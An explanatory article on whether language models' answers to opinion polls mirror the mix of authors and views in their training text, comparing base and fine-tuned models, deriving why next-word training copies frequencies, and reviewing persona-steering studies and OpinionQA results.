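# Do language models' opinions mirror the mix of people and views in their training text?

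## What it means for a model to mirror its training text

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing text. Since about 2022, researchers have been asking such models questions from opinion polls and comparing their answers with people's. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison with a 2019 survey of Americans by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. One of the questions was "How would you describe your household's financial situation?" A language model answers this even though it has no household, and its answer depends a good deal on the type of model.

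The people Pew polled chose a range of answers. A *base model*, trained only to predict text, also gives replies that differ a good deal when it answers the same question a hundred times. A *fine-tuned model*, the kind behind a chatbot, tends to write much the same reply each time, even when told to "reflect the full range of American opinion". In this study, the fine-tuned models' replies had 8 to 14 times as many word pairs in common as the base models' replies did.

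The study's error figures are averages over 59 economic questions with four answers each, so the error on any single question may be higher or lower. The larger version of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data, is an example. About 25 of every 100 of the base model's answers would have to move to a different option to match the public's, compared with about 43 for the fine-tuned version. The base model does no better on this measure than a program that spreads its answers evenly over the four options, which would also need about 25 moved. A second metric measures how far along the scale the answers must move, so near misses count for less. On that metric, the base model is closer to the public (0.39 places per answer) than the even spread is (0.55), and the fine-tuned model is further away than either (0.65).

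### Base models and fine-tuned models

Every model of this kind is trained on a body of text called a *training corpus*. For Olmo 3, the main part is about four terabytes of text, largely web pages. During training, the model receives a stretch of text without its continuation and assigns a probability to each word that might come next (strictly, to each *token*, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually followed. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

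The training procedure doesn't label some authors as sensible and others as cranks. Suppose a corpus contains many passages that begin "The new bypass was a", some continuing with "disaster" and others with "success". A model scores best if the probability it gives each ending matches how often that ending occurs. A model that gave all its probability to the more common ending would score very badly each time the other one appeared.

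The result is a base model, which continues documents rather than answering questions. To get a poll answer from one, Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the beginning of an interview transcript, with the pollster's question followed by the label for the participant's reply, and had the model continue the text.

Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning, of which two kinds matter here.

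In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect example dialogues in which a user asks for something and an assistant responds well, then train the model further on them. This changes the training text but not the method, which is still next-word prediction, as Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*

*Preference fine-tuning* uses pairs of answers to the same request. A paid human judge or another model picks the better answer in each pair, and training makes answers like that one more probable and answers like the other less probable. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a scoring model on these choices and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model directly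 on the pairs, without a scoring model. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a further stage that Ceron and colleagues left out of their analysis because its data are mostly mathematics and code.

The dialogues for Olmo 3 come to about three gigabytes and the preference pairs to less than one, together roughly a thousandth of the main corpus. They may still matter, because next-word training penalises a model for neglecting the less common answer, whereas preference training favours whichever answer the judge liked better, however many people would have given the other one.

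### What counts as a model's opinion

Researchers compare a model's *opinion distribution* with that of the people in a poll. A group's opinion distribution is the share of people who chose each answer, and a model's is the probability that it gives each answer. Researchers commonly measure a model's distribution in two ways.

One is to print the question with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter as the next word. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the first large survey study of this sort, worked in this way. Say that a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and leaves the other half of its probability on words that are not answers at all. The researcher discards that half and rescales the rest, which gives 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. (The discarded part can be large. For some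 models in that study the letters took only about 30 percent of the probability on average.)

The other way is to let the model reply in its own words many times, then sort the replies into the survey's options. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a second language model to do the sorting. It agreed with a human annotator on 74 percent of a test sample and could match roughly four-fifths of the base models' replies to an option. This method avoids the problem with answer letters but introduces sorting errors.

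Neither method covers answers that don't fit the questionnaire's options. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) reports that on contested yes-or-no questions, the base version of Llama 2, an older Meta model, mostly took one side, while the fine-tuned version mostly set out both. If the fine-tuned version had been forced to pick a multiple-choice answer, it would have looked more partisan than it does in use.

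Mirroring, as used here, concerns a model's own answers, which can differ from its estimates of how the public answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o, a fine-tuned OpenAI model, answer 100 Pew questions in the roles of 100 imaginary Americans. The pooled answers missed the real distribution by 46 in every 100. When the researchers asked the model to estimate the percentages instead, it missed by 22 in every 100. So a model can carry a fair amount of information about the spread of opinion without showing that spread in its own answers.

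Most of these researchers do not claim that the model believes anything. Santurkar and colleagues explain in a footnote that they write "LM opinions" for brevity and mean the opinions of the people who helped make the model. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, define a model's ideology as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses. They compare this to how political scientists place a legislator on a left-right scale from recorded votes, without knowing what the legislator privately thinks. Ceron and colleagues prefer the word "stance" to "bias" because "bias" suggests a fault that needs correcting.

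Comparing models with legislators has limits. Friends, party and the discomfort of contradicting themselves put some pressure on people to keep their views consistent. A model has no such pressures, and its answers can change with the wording of the question or the role the prompt assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of answer distributions, one for each role and set of instructions, rather than a single ideology. This makes mirroring harder to assess, because someone has to decide which prompt elicits the model's ordinary answers.

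### Four things a model might mirror

If a model's answers do resemble something, "people" is too vague a description of it, as the example of an invented town shows.

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, and its council wants to close the high street to cars. A proper poll would find 40 percent of the adults in favour. Only 100 of them write on the town's web forum. These 100 are younger than the rest, and 60 of them favour the plan. Four furious opponents write 26 posts each about it, and the other 96 people write one each. That makes 60 posts for the plan and 140 against, so 30 percent of the posts are favourable. A company trains a base model on the forum and hires ten people, nine of whom like the plan, to judge the model's answers during fine-tuning.

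Four different numbers could now pass for the opinion that the model ought to reflect:

- 40 percent, for the general population;
- 60 percent, for the people who write online, each counted once;
- 30 percent, for the text, in which a person counts as often as he or she writes;
- 90 percent, for those who fine-tune the model.

A base model that supported the plan 30% of the time would accurately mirror the forum's posts. That figure would differ from the level of support in the town by ten percentage points, and from the level among the forum's members by thirty.

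These gaps also exist in real training data. Pew draws addresses at random from a postal list, lends tablets to households without internet access, and weights the replies to make up for those who don't respond. Nobody does this for the web. The text also doesn't fully represent its writers. Developers filter it, and Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief on the survey study, counts the crowd workers who do some of the filtering among those who shape a model. A page may also quote views that its author rejects. The text's age can create another gap. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025 with a 2019 poll, and say it is unclear whether such a model reproduces the opinions of one period or a blend of many.

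The *corpus mix*, meaning the shares of the training corpus that come from each kind of author or express each viewpoint, is the third of these quantities, the 30 percent in the town forum example. Most survey studies instead compare models with the general population, because polls of it exist. Whether a model agrees with a national poll does not show whether it matches its corpus mix.

### The diffuse-prior account

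According to the *diffuse-prior account*, a model's dispositions come from statistical regularities spread over very many training documents, rather than from a few influential ones. The "prior" is what the model expects before a prompt gives it any specific information. On this account, the distribution of opinions in a base model's answers should follow the distribution in its training text. If 30% of the relevant text favours closing the street, and the prompt gives no hint of who is speaking, about 30% of the answers should favour it. Deleting ten essays should make almost no difference, but changing the proportions across the whole corpus should shift the answers accordingly.

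A model continues the text in front of it, so the relevant mix is the one in text that resembles the prompt. An interview transcript resembles some parts of the web much more than others, and a hint about the speaker should shift the answer towards what such speakers write. Grief-Albert and colleagues found some sign of this when they had the imaginary participant first say that he or she was a Democrat, or very conservative, or a Protestant. The base models' answers reproduced fairly well which of six groups are close in opinion and which are far apart, though the differences were only about 70 percent of their real size. The answers were again compared with a poll rather than the corpus, so the result fits the account but doesn't test it directly.

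Survey researchers have seldom stated this account formally. Santurkar and colleagues came closest, in a remark. They noticed that base models from two different companies matched the same sorts of Americans best, and suggested that the models, all trained on snapshots of the internet, "mimic similar pools of human writers". This was a guess, since they had not examined the snapshots. Ceron and colleagues later examined training corpora and found a strong correlation between the stances in the text and those of the models.

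### Two rival explanations

A rival explanation is that the answers are artefacts of the questionnaire. A model may choose "A" because it comes first, regardless of its content, which is called *ordering bias*. Or it may have no tendency at all and answer at random, which can make it look more representative than a model with a consistent opinion. If the public splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options, a model that picks at random gives each option 25 percent, and 20 of every 100 answers would have to change to match the public. For a model that always gives the public's most common answer, 60 would have to change.

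*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) found that base models were nearly always closer than fine-tuned ones to the poll answers of Americans and Japanese. The researchers then shuffled each model's probabilities among the answers, which keeps the amount of spread but removes any link to what the answers say. The match generally got worse, so part of it had depended on content. But on the poll questions, the shuffled base models were still closer to the public than the shuffled fine-tuned ones, so a good part of their advantage doesn't depend on which answers they favor.

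The other rival explanation is that a model's opinions come from fine-tuning. On this view, the model gets its command of language and its stock of arguments from the corpus, but the people who write the dialogues and judge the answers decide which side it takes. The chatbot in the invented town would favour the plan because nine of its ten judges did, and counting forum posts would do little to explain its opinion.

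The two rival explanations can both be true, since the questionnaire objection applies most strongly to base models and the fine-tuning explanation applies only to fine-tuned ones. If base models' answers are artefacts of the questionnaire, they should stop matching the corpus when researchers reorder the answer options or remove them. If fine-tuning supplies the opinions, two models trained on different corpora but fine-tuned the same way should express the same views, and a base model should show little trace of the views its fine-tuned version expresses.

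## How the mix of authors could become a distribution of answers

The diffuse-prior account needs a mechanism that links the people who wrote a corpus to the answers a model gives. The mechanism combines the scoring rule used in next-word training with the way a prompt narrows down whose text is relevant.

### Why copying frequencies gives the lowest error

Training scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This score is the *loss*, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and becomes very large as the probability approaches 0.

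Suppose a certain opening occurs many times in a corpus, and "yes" follows it 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent. If the model gives "yes" the probability p, its average loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

A model that gives "yes" a probability of p = 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because its loss on each "no" is 4.6. At p = 0.5, the average loss is only 0.69. The minimum is 0.61, at p = 0.7, which is the frequency of "yes" in the text. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), whose only solution is p = 0.7, and the same algebra works for any other frequency. With more than two continuations, the average loss is the entropy of the text (how evenly its continuations are spread), which no model can reduce, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text.

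The logarithm matters because, if training only counted correct guesses, the best policy would be to guess "yes" every time, which would be right in 70 cases out of 100. Guessing "yes" 70 percent of the time would be right in only 58.

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) says this is why base models are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match the statistics of their training data. It adds that fine-tuning makes the match much worse.

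### A mixture over types of author

Most prompts don't occur word for word anywhere in the corpus, so there is no frequency to copy. A model can still predict well if it picks up, from the text so far, what sort of person is writing. Its answer is then a weighted average over types of author:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(g | prompt) × p(answer | g), summed over all types g

Here p(g | prompt) is the probability that an author of type g wrote the text so far, and p(answer | g) is how often such authors give the answer. This is a simplification, because p(answer | g) should also depend on the prompt. People may answer a pollster differently than they would answer on a web forum.

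Suppose authors of type L say yes to a question 90 percent of the time and authors of type R say yes 20 percent of the time. The share of yes answers then depends on the weight each type receives.

| Basis for the weights | Weight of L | Yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each type is half of the population | 50% | 55% |
| L is 65% of the people who write | 65% | 65.5% |
| L writes 80% of the text | 80% | 76% |
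| L writes 80% of the text, but R's text resembles a questionnaire four times as often | 50% | 55% |

L's share rises from 65 percent of authors to 80 percent of text if each L author writes a little over twice as much as each R author. In the last row, a corpus of a million passages would have 800,000 by L authors and 200,000 by R authors. One percent of L's passages and four percent of R's look like answers to a questionnaire, which makes 8,000 from each type. A questionnaire prompt therefore favours neither type, and the model's answer is yes 55 percent of the time, the same rate as in the population.

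So a badly skewed corpus can yield a representative answer. The skew can also grow. If L's text were instead the more questionnaire-like by the same factor, the share of yes answers would rise to 86 percent. The account predicts the frequencies that go with a given prompt, which can differ greatly from those in the whole corpus. A researcher who counted all million passages and expected 76 percent would wrongly conclude that the model in the last row had failed to mirror its text.

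This also makes the account rather hard to refute, because two types can produce any figure between 20 and 90 percent if the weights can be chosen freely. To test it fairly, researchers need either to estimate the weights without using the model's own answers or to predict the effect of a change to the corpus before measuring it.

### How a prompt changes the weights

The formula has a precursor in work on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If the prompt includes the examples "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 can continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", even though nobody trained it specifically to do this.

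Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that language models can learn from examples in a prompt because their training documents stick to a theme. In their mathematical model, each training document starts with the random choice of a hidden "concept", such as the pattern of a short biography, which governs which words tend to follow which. To predict the next word well, a language model has to infer the concept from the words so far. Its output is then an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. This is the mixture formula with concepts in place of author types.

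Under Bayes' rule, each type's weight is how common that type is multiplied by how likely it is to have written the prompt. In the last row of the table, L's weight is 0.8 × 1 and R's is 0.2 × 4, so they tie at 0.8.

Suppose the questionnaire already contains one answer, a "no" to an earlier question that divides the types in the same way. R authors say no 80 percent of the time and L authors 10 percent, so this answer is eight times as likely to come from R. L's weight falls from a half to a ninth, and the probability of a yes to the next question falls from 55 to 28 percent. After a second "no" it is 21 percent, close to R's own rate of 20 percent. Xie and colleagues proved a similar result for their hidden concepts, showing that as examples accumulate, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks towards zero and only the right one still affects the prediction.

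Xie and colleagues' proof has to cover prompts that look odd beside the training text, since ordinary documents don't string together first lines from unrelated biographies. The proof holds if each example provides more information about the concept than the odd format removes. They did not study opinions, but the same condition matters for opinion surveys because a poll question with lettered options is also an odd piece of text. Their experiments used a small artificial dataset. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since extended the Bayesian treatment to large models, and *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, lists later work that drops some of the restrictive assumptions.

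In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treated the author as the hidden variable. He imagined an encyclopedia with three kinds of contributor in equal numbers. Some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article has one author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each a list of ten statements, and trained a small language model on them without labeling the authors.

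A third of the training text came from each of three kinds of contributor, and the trained model's articles kept almost the same mix. Of those articles, 31 percent fitted the first kind, 33 percent the second, and 36 percent only the third, which believes everything. By the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the contributor's type from the model's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that state to its average value for the first kind, the model wrote that kind's statements 89 percent of the time.

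The model as a whole believes neither set of statements, since one article may contradict the next. Andreas draws the same conclusion about models trained on web text. People with various beliefs and aims write that text, and he describes the model as "just a smoothed version" of the distribution of what they write. His encyclopedia is a very favourable case, though, because it has three distinct types of author, plenty of text from each, and no disagreement within a type except among those who believe everything.

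Andreas also discusses an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans that shows how far a prompt can shift the answers of a model trained on real text. They collected questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions. The training text was the same each time, so the overall count of right and wrong answers in it could not have predicted all three results.

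### What the account predicts

The account predicts that answers will vary between separate runs but be consistent within each run. If a researcher starts a hundred new questionnaires under the conditions in the table's last row, the first answer should be yes in about 55 of them. Within one questionnaire, the later answers should be consistent with the earlier ones, because the earlier ones have already indicated the type of author.

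The prediction about spread holds only if the researcher samples from the model's probabilities without changing them. Many studies lower the "temperature" setting, which makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a 76 percent chance of "yes" becomes 84 percent. Fine-tuning also narrows the spread, for other reasons.

A description of the speaker, or *persona*, should change the weights but not each type's answer rates. Telling the model that the speaker is an R should bring the yes answers down towards 20 percent. It shouldn't push them to 2 percent unless the description picks out a more extreme group within R. The language of the prompt works in the same way. A question in Polish resembles text by people who write in Polish, so a model may answer differently in Polish and English while copying its corpus correctly in both.

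Changing the corpus should change the answers in proportion. The two types' rates differ by 70 percentage points, so every ten points of weight that L gains in the relevant text should add seven points to the yes answers. New text that is nothing like the prompt should have little effect. A change in the mix should also hardly matter if the prompt includes a persona that settles the author's type, because no uncertainty about the author remains. Researchers can check these predictions by retraining a model on an altered mix, which is more demanding than comparing an existing model with a poll.

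### Tests with personas on GPT-3

Political scientists tested the prediction about personas early on. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) coined the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups. They assumed that a model contains many distributions of answers and that a suitable prompt can select the one for a particular group.

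Their method, *silicon sampling*, turns the details of each real respondent in a representative survey into a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and lets the model continue it. This produces a sample of simulated people. In the mixture formula, the survey supplies the weights and the model supplies only the answer rates for each kind of person. This is meant to correct for the unrepresentative mix of people who write online. A good result therefore supports the idea that models learn how different groups answer, but it is not evidence that a model without a persona follows its corpus mix.

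For the main test, the researchers based the backstories on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, in three election years. Each backstory gave up to ten details about a respondent, including race, age, party and church attendance. The researchers then measured the probability that GPT-3 would complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name, and did the same for the other two years.

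| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, respondents | Same vote, everyone | Same vote, strong partisans | Same vote, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it cannot have copied the 2020 result. Still, much of the agreement is unsurprising because most backstories stated the person's party. When the researchers removed backstory details in turn, party proved more informative than ideology. With both removed, the remaining eight details together still predicted votes better than any one of them did, so GPT-3 was combining information from several details.

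The agreement figures test the mixture formula less well than they seem to, because Argyle and colleagues counted any probability above one half as a vote for the Republican. Suppose 60 percent of a group votes Republican. A model that gives each member a 60 percent chance of voting Republican matches the distribution exactly, and a model that gives each member a 99 percent chance is badly wrong, but both score 60 percent agreement. The poor agreement for independents, which the researchers treat as the one exception to their result, is therefore hard to interpret. GPT-3 may have captured little about how independents vote, or it may have correctly given them probabilities near one half.

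The other two tests used richer output. In one, GPT-3 and real Americans each listed four words describing Democrats and Republicans, and 2,873 paid evaluators judged the lists. The evaluators took 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's to be human. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance for either. The backstories had therefore influenced GPT-3's words somewhat less than real partisanship influences people's.

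In the remaining test, the model saw a respondent's answers to eleven interview questions and supplied the twelfth. The researchers measured how strongly each pair of answers went together, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the strengths in the simulated and the real data differed on average by −0.026. (Errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average.)

Later results are more mixed. Lyman and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, repeated the word-list test on base and fine-tuned versions of newer open models. The base models described the parties more negatively than people did, and the fine-tuned models described them more positively. The writer's party was usually easier to recognise from the fine-tuned models' lists, which were closer to the human lists in this respect. A base model may therefore contain a group's opinions even if a short backstory isn't enough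 to bring them out.

Work outside the United States suggests that personas help but fall well short of the ideal. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study by Wang that compared simulated answers with the European Social Survey. Without a country label, the simulated country averages did not correlate with the real ones (median correlation −0.03). With the label, the median correlation was 0.52, though it varied widely between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

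### Where the idealisation fails

The derivation assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Xie and colleagues similarly assume that their model fits the training distribution exactly. A real model has a limited number of internal values and cannot keep separate frequencies for every kind of author and every question. It has to share what it learns across similar contexts, so it is likely to represent a small group's unusual views as closer to those of larger, similar groups than they are. This is one meaning of "smoothed" in Andreas's description.

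A low training loss also doesn't determine how a model responds to a given prompt. Xie and colleagues found that, on the artificial dataset, larger models were better at in-context learning than smaller ones with the same training loss. Andreas points out that models can learn the wrong hidden variables, and that they don't stay consistent with the person they are imitating. He quotes a GPT-3 sample in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her as a child.

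Duplicated text causes a different problem. The loss counts every copy of a passage, so an author whose words appear on a thousand sites counts a thousand times. If 4,000 copies of a single favourable passage were added to the 16,000 questionnaire-like passages, 55 percent of which say yes, the yes share would rise to 64 percent because of one author. A model that answers yes 64 percent of the time would still be copying frequencies correctly. But the influence would no longer be spread over very many documents, as it is in the diffuse-prior account, and if the model has memorised the passage, its answer may depend on whether the prompt resembles the passage's opening. Developers change how much each author counts again when they delete duplicates or repeat sources they consider good. The relevant mix is the one the model trains on, which may differ from the mix in the raw collection.

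The formula leaves out the order of training, because the lowest loss depends on how often each continuation occurs, not when. Actual training adjusts the model a little at a time and stops before reaching the minimum. If most of R's text comes early and most of L's comes late, the finished model may lean further towards L than the totals would suggest, because the later adjustments partly overwrite the earlier ones. The size of this effect depends on the training schedule and can't be estimated from a count of the corpus.

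The hardest problem in testing the account is text that expresses no opinion on the question. A corpus might contain accident statistics for high streets, a report on shop takings after a road closure, and a medical article on exhaust fumes, none of which addresses whether a town should close its high street to cars. Yet a model that has learned their contents may assign one answer a higher probability than the other, just as a reader of the same documents might come to favour one side. The model's opinion would still come from many documents, so the account would hold in a loose sense, but the opinion would not follow from the shares of text for and against the closure. A researcher who counted only the passages that take a side would miss the opinion's source.

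## What surveys of base and fine-tuned models found

For their survey study, Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA, and later studies have reused its questions and scoring. Most of the fine-tuned models in the 2023 study best matched different groups of Americans than the base models did. But the models matched some groups only slightly better than others, and most of the fine-tuned models matched nearly every group worse than the base models did.

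### How OpinionQA works

The test consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on subjects such as guns, privacy, race and family life. Thousands of people took part in each poll. Pew asked them for their age, income, religion and nine other personal details, which the researchers used to work out a separate opinion distribution for each of 60 groups, such as Southerners and widowed people.

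Each prompt gave the question, the lettered options in Pew's order, and a cue for the answer. The researchers estimated the model's opinion distribution from the probabilities of the letters. They had to guess some of these probabilities because OpenAI disclosed only the 100 most likely next words, and AI21 Labs, the other company whose models they tested, disclosed only the ten most likely. If a letter was missing from the list, they gave it the highest probability it could have had.

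Many questions also let people refuse to answer. A refusal doesn't fit on a scale that runs from "a great deal" to "not at all", so the researchers excluded refusals before rescaling and compared refusal rates separately. About 1.5 percent of the public's answers were refusals. The four base models gave the refusal option 13 to 21 percent of the probability, and OpenAI's three largest fine-tuned models gave it 2 to 4 percent. Excluding refusals therefore discards much more of a base model's answer than of the public's.

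To compare two opinion distributions, the researchers measured how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one into the other. Moving all the answers by one option costs 1, and moving half of them by one option costs 0.5. The smallest total cost that does the job is the *Wasserstein distance*, or WD. For a question with N options, the score is

1 − WD / (N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Its average over all the questions is the model's representativeness. (Where the last option is a hedge such as "neither", it counts as the middle of the scale.)

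Suppose the public splits 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over four options and a model splits 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. To turn the public's answers into the model's, 0.3 has to move three places, from the first option to the last, and 0.1 one place, from the second to the third. The distance is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, and the score is 1 − 1.0/3 = 0.67.

A model can reverse the public's opinions exactly and still score 0.67. A model that always gives the public's most common answer scores no higher, and one that spreads its answers evenly scores 0.83. A fall in the score may therefore mean that a model now favours the opposite answer, or only that its answers no longer vary.

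### Which Americans the models matched

The nine models are all obsolete now. Four were base models (ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs), and the other five had been fine-tuned in some way. The scores below are for seven of the nine, with each fine-tuned model listed under its closest base model.

| Model | Type | Very conservative | Very liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
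|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Base | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| text-ada-001 | Fine-tuned | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| davinci | Base | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-001 | Fine-tuned | 0.697 | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-003 | Fine-tuned | 0.661 | 0.711 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande | Base | 0.805 | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Fine-tuned | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

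The clearest contrast is between the base model ada and text-davinci-003. Ada matched very conservative people slightly better than very liberal ones, and poorer people better than richer ones. Text-davinci-003 showed the opposite pattern in both cases. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people.

The views of text-davinci-003 were further than ada's from those of both liberals and conservatives. Its score was 0.080 lower than ada's for very liberal people and 0.150 lower for very conservative people. On income, it was 0.141 lower for the poorest group and 0.099 lower for the richest. The "shift" toward liberal and richer people therefore means only that the score fell less for them than for conservative and poorer people. Within either model, scores for the two ends of the political scale differ by at most 0.05, and those for the two ends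 of the income scale by less than 0.03. Much of the overall fall probably reflects narrower answers, since text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option.

The two models are also hard to compare. Ada had 350 million parameters and text-davinci-003 had 175 billion, and the larger model was derived from a different base model, code-davinci-002. More similar pairs show a less consistent pattern. Between ada and text-ada-001, the scores fell by about a tenth for everyone, and text-ada-001 still matched very conservative people better than very liberal ones. Davinci and text-davinci-001 are the same size, but davinci matched very conservative people better by 0.004, while text-davinci-001 matched very liberal people better by 0.011. Both matched poorer people slightly better than richer ones.

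The pair from AI21 Labs is the most informative, because fine-tuning hardly lowered its scores. A lead of 0.025 for very conservative people became a lead of 0.004 for very liberal people. The score for very liberal people barely moved, so nearly all of the change was a poorer match with conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues say this fine-tuned model behaves much like a base model. That is true of its overall level, but its political tilt moved about twice as far as the one in the davinci pair. (They also warn that j1-grande may itself have had some fine-tuning, since the company published few details.)

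Each of the 60 groups had opinions closer to those of the American public than any of the nine models did. Most of the models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

Santurkar and colleagues single out people aged 65 and over and the widowed as groups that all the models matched poorly. Their tables support this for base models. Ada scored 0.828 for people under 30 and 0.800 for people aged 65 and over, and 0.828 for the never-married and 0.807 for the widowed. The differences almost disappear in text-davinci-003, which scored 0.700 for the youngest adults and 0.698 for the oldest. It matched older people poorly because its match with every group was poor. The researchers mention that OpenAI had hired almost no annotators over 65, but this can't explain the age gap, which is wider in the base models, trained without annotators.

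The base models of both companies best matched the opinions of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. The researchers conjectured that the models imitate similar pools of writers. If so, this is a strange profile for web text. Ada scored 0.835 for people who never finished high school and 0.800 for people with postgraduate degrees, although the first group probably doesn't write most of the internet. Models that answer nearly at random would also resemble one another, and they would score best with the groups whose answers are most evenly spread.

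### Telling the model whom to answer for

The scores so far come from prompts that do not mention a speaker. Santurkar and colleagues also tried *steering*, or telling the model whose answers to give. They steered models toward 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. The prompt introduced the group through an answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, a line of autobiography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member.

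Steering improved most models slightly, but ada hardly at all. Each group's match improved by about the same amount, so the groups that had matched best before steering generally still matched best after it. text-davinci-003 scored 0.748 when the prompt described a conservative and 0.773 when it described a liberal, while the base model davinci scored 0.845 and 0.828. So even with an explicit label, the fine-tuned model imitated conservatives less well than liberals, and it imitated both less well than the base model did.

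These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance. For each question, the researchers kept whichever of the three introductions gave the highest score, which will raise the score even if the label has no effect. If a persona works as the mixture formula predicts, it should help most where the model's ordinary answers are furthest from the group's, so an equal gain for every group is weak evidence that personas work this way.

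A model's steerability, meaning its ability to take on other opinions when asked, can also change with little change in its default opinions. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have different majorities. After training on one group's answers, a model sided with that group 93 percent of the time by default, and its steerability was 31 percent. Further training only to recognise the positions involved raised steerability to 66 percent, higher than in the original base model, while the model still sided with the group 90 percent of the time by default. A fine-tuned model that answers like a liberal when asked to be a conservative may therefore still have the conservative's answers available.

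### One model, several sorts of people

A model can resemble liberals on average without resembling them on every subject. Santurkar and colleagues identified the group each model matched best across all topics, then measured the share of topics on which that group was still the best match. Averaged over traits such as religion, income and ideology, this share was 62 percent for ada, 58 percent for text-davinci-003 and 39 percent for text-ada-001. On questions about religion, even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best.

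They call the result a patchwork of opinions. But we should expect some patchiness from the scoring, because a handful of questions can change which group comes first when the groups' scores differ by only one or two hundredths.

Later studies using other methods reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ceron and others in which most models favoured particular policies, but there was too little evidence that their outlook was consistent across subjects. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 41 models with voters in the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They found that Mistral Large, a French company's model, took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Across all the models and subjects, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat,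 and about 3 percent were to the right of the average strong Republican. Most of the leftward lean came from positions on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters.

This matters because the diffuse-prior account concerns one question at a time. A corpus could easily contain mostly liberal text about climate and mostly conservative text about religion, and a model that mirrored it would also lean different ways on different topics. A single left-right score for the whole model could hide how well or badly it matches the corpus on each question.

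### Beyond the United States

OpinionQA covers only Americans. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a counterpart called GlobalOpinionQA, built from 2,556 questions. Most come from Pew's surveys in other countries and the rest from the World Values Survey, an international research project. The researchers tested one fine-tuned model from Anthropic, their employer. Their similarity measure ignores the order of the answer options, so their scores can't be compared with OpinionQA's.

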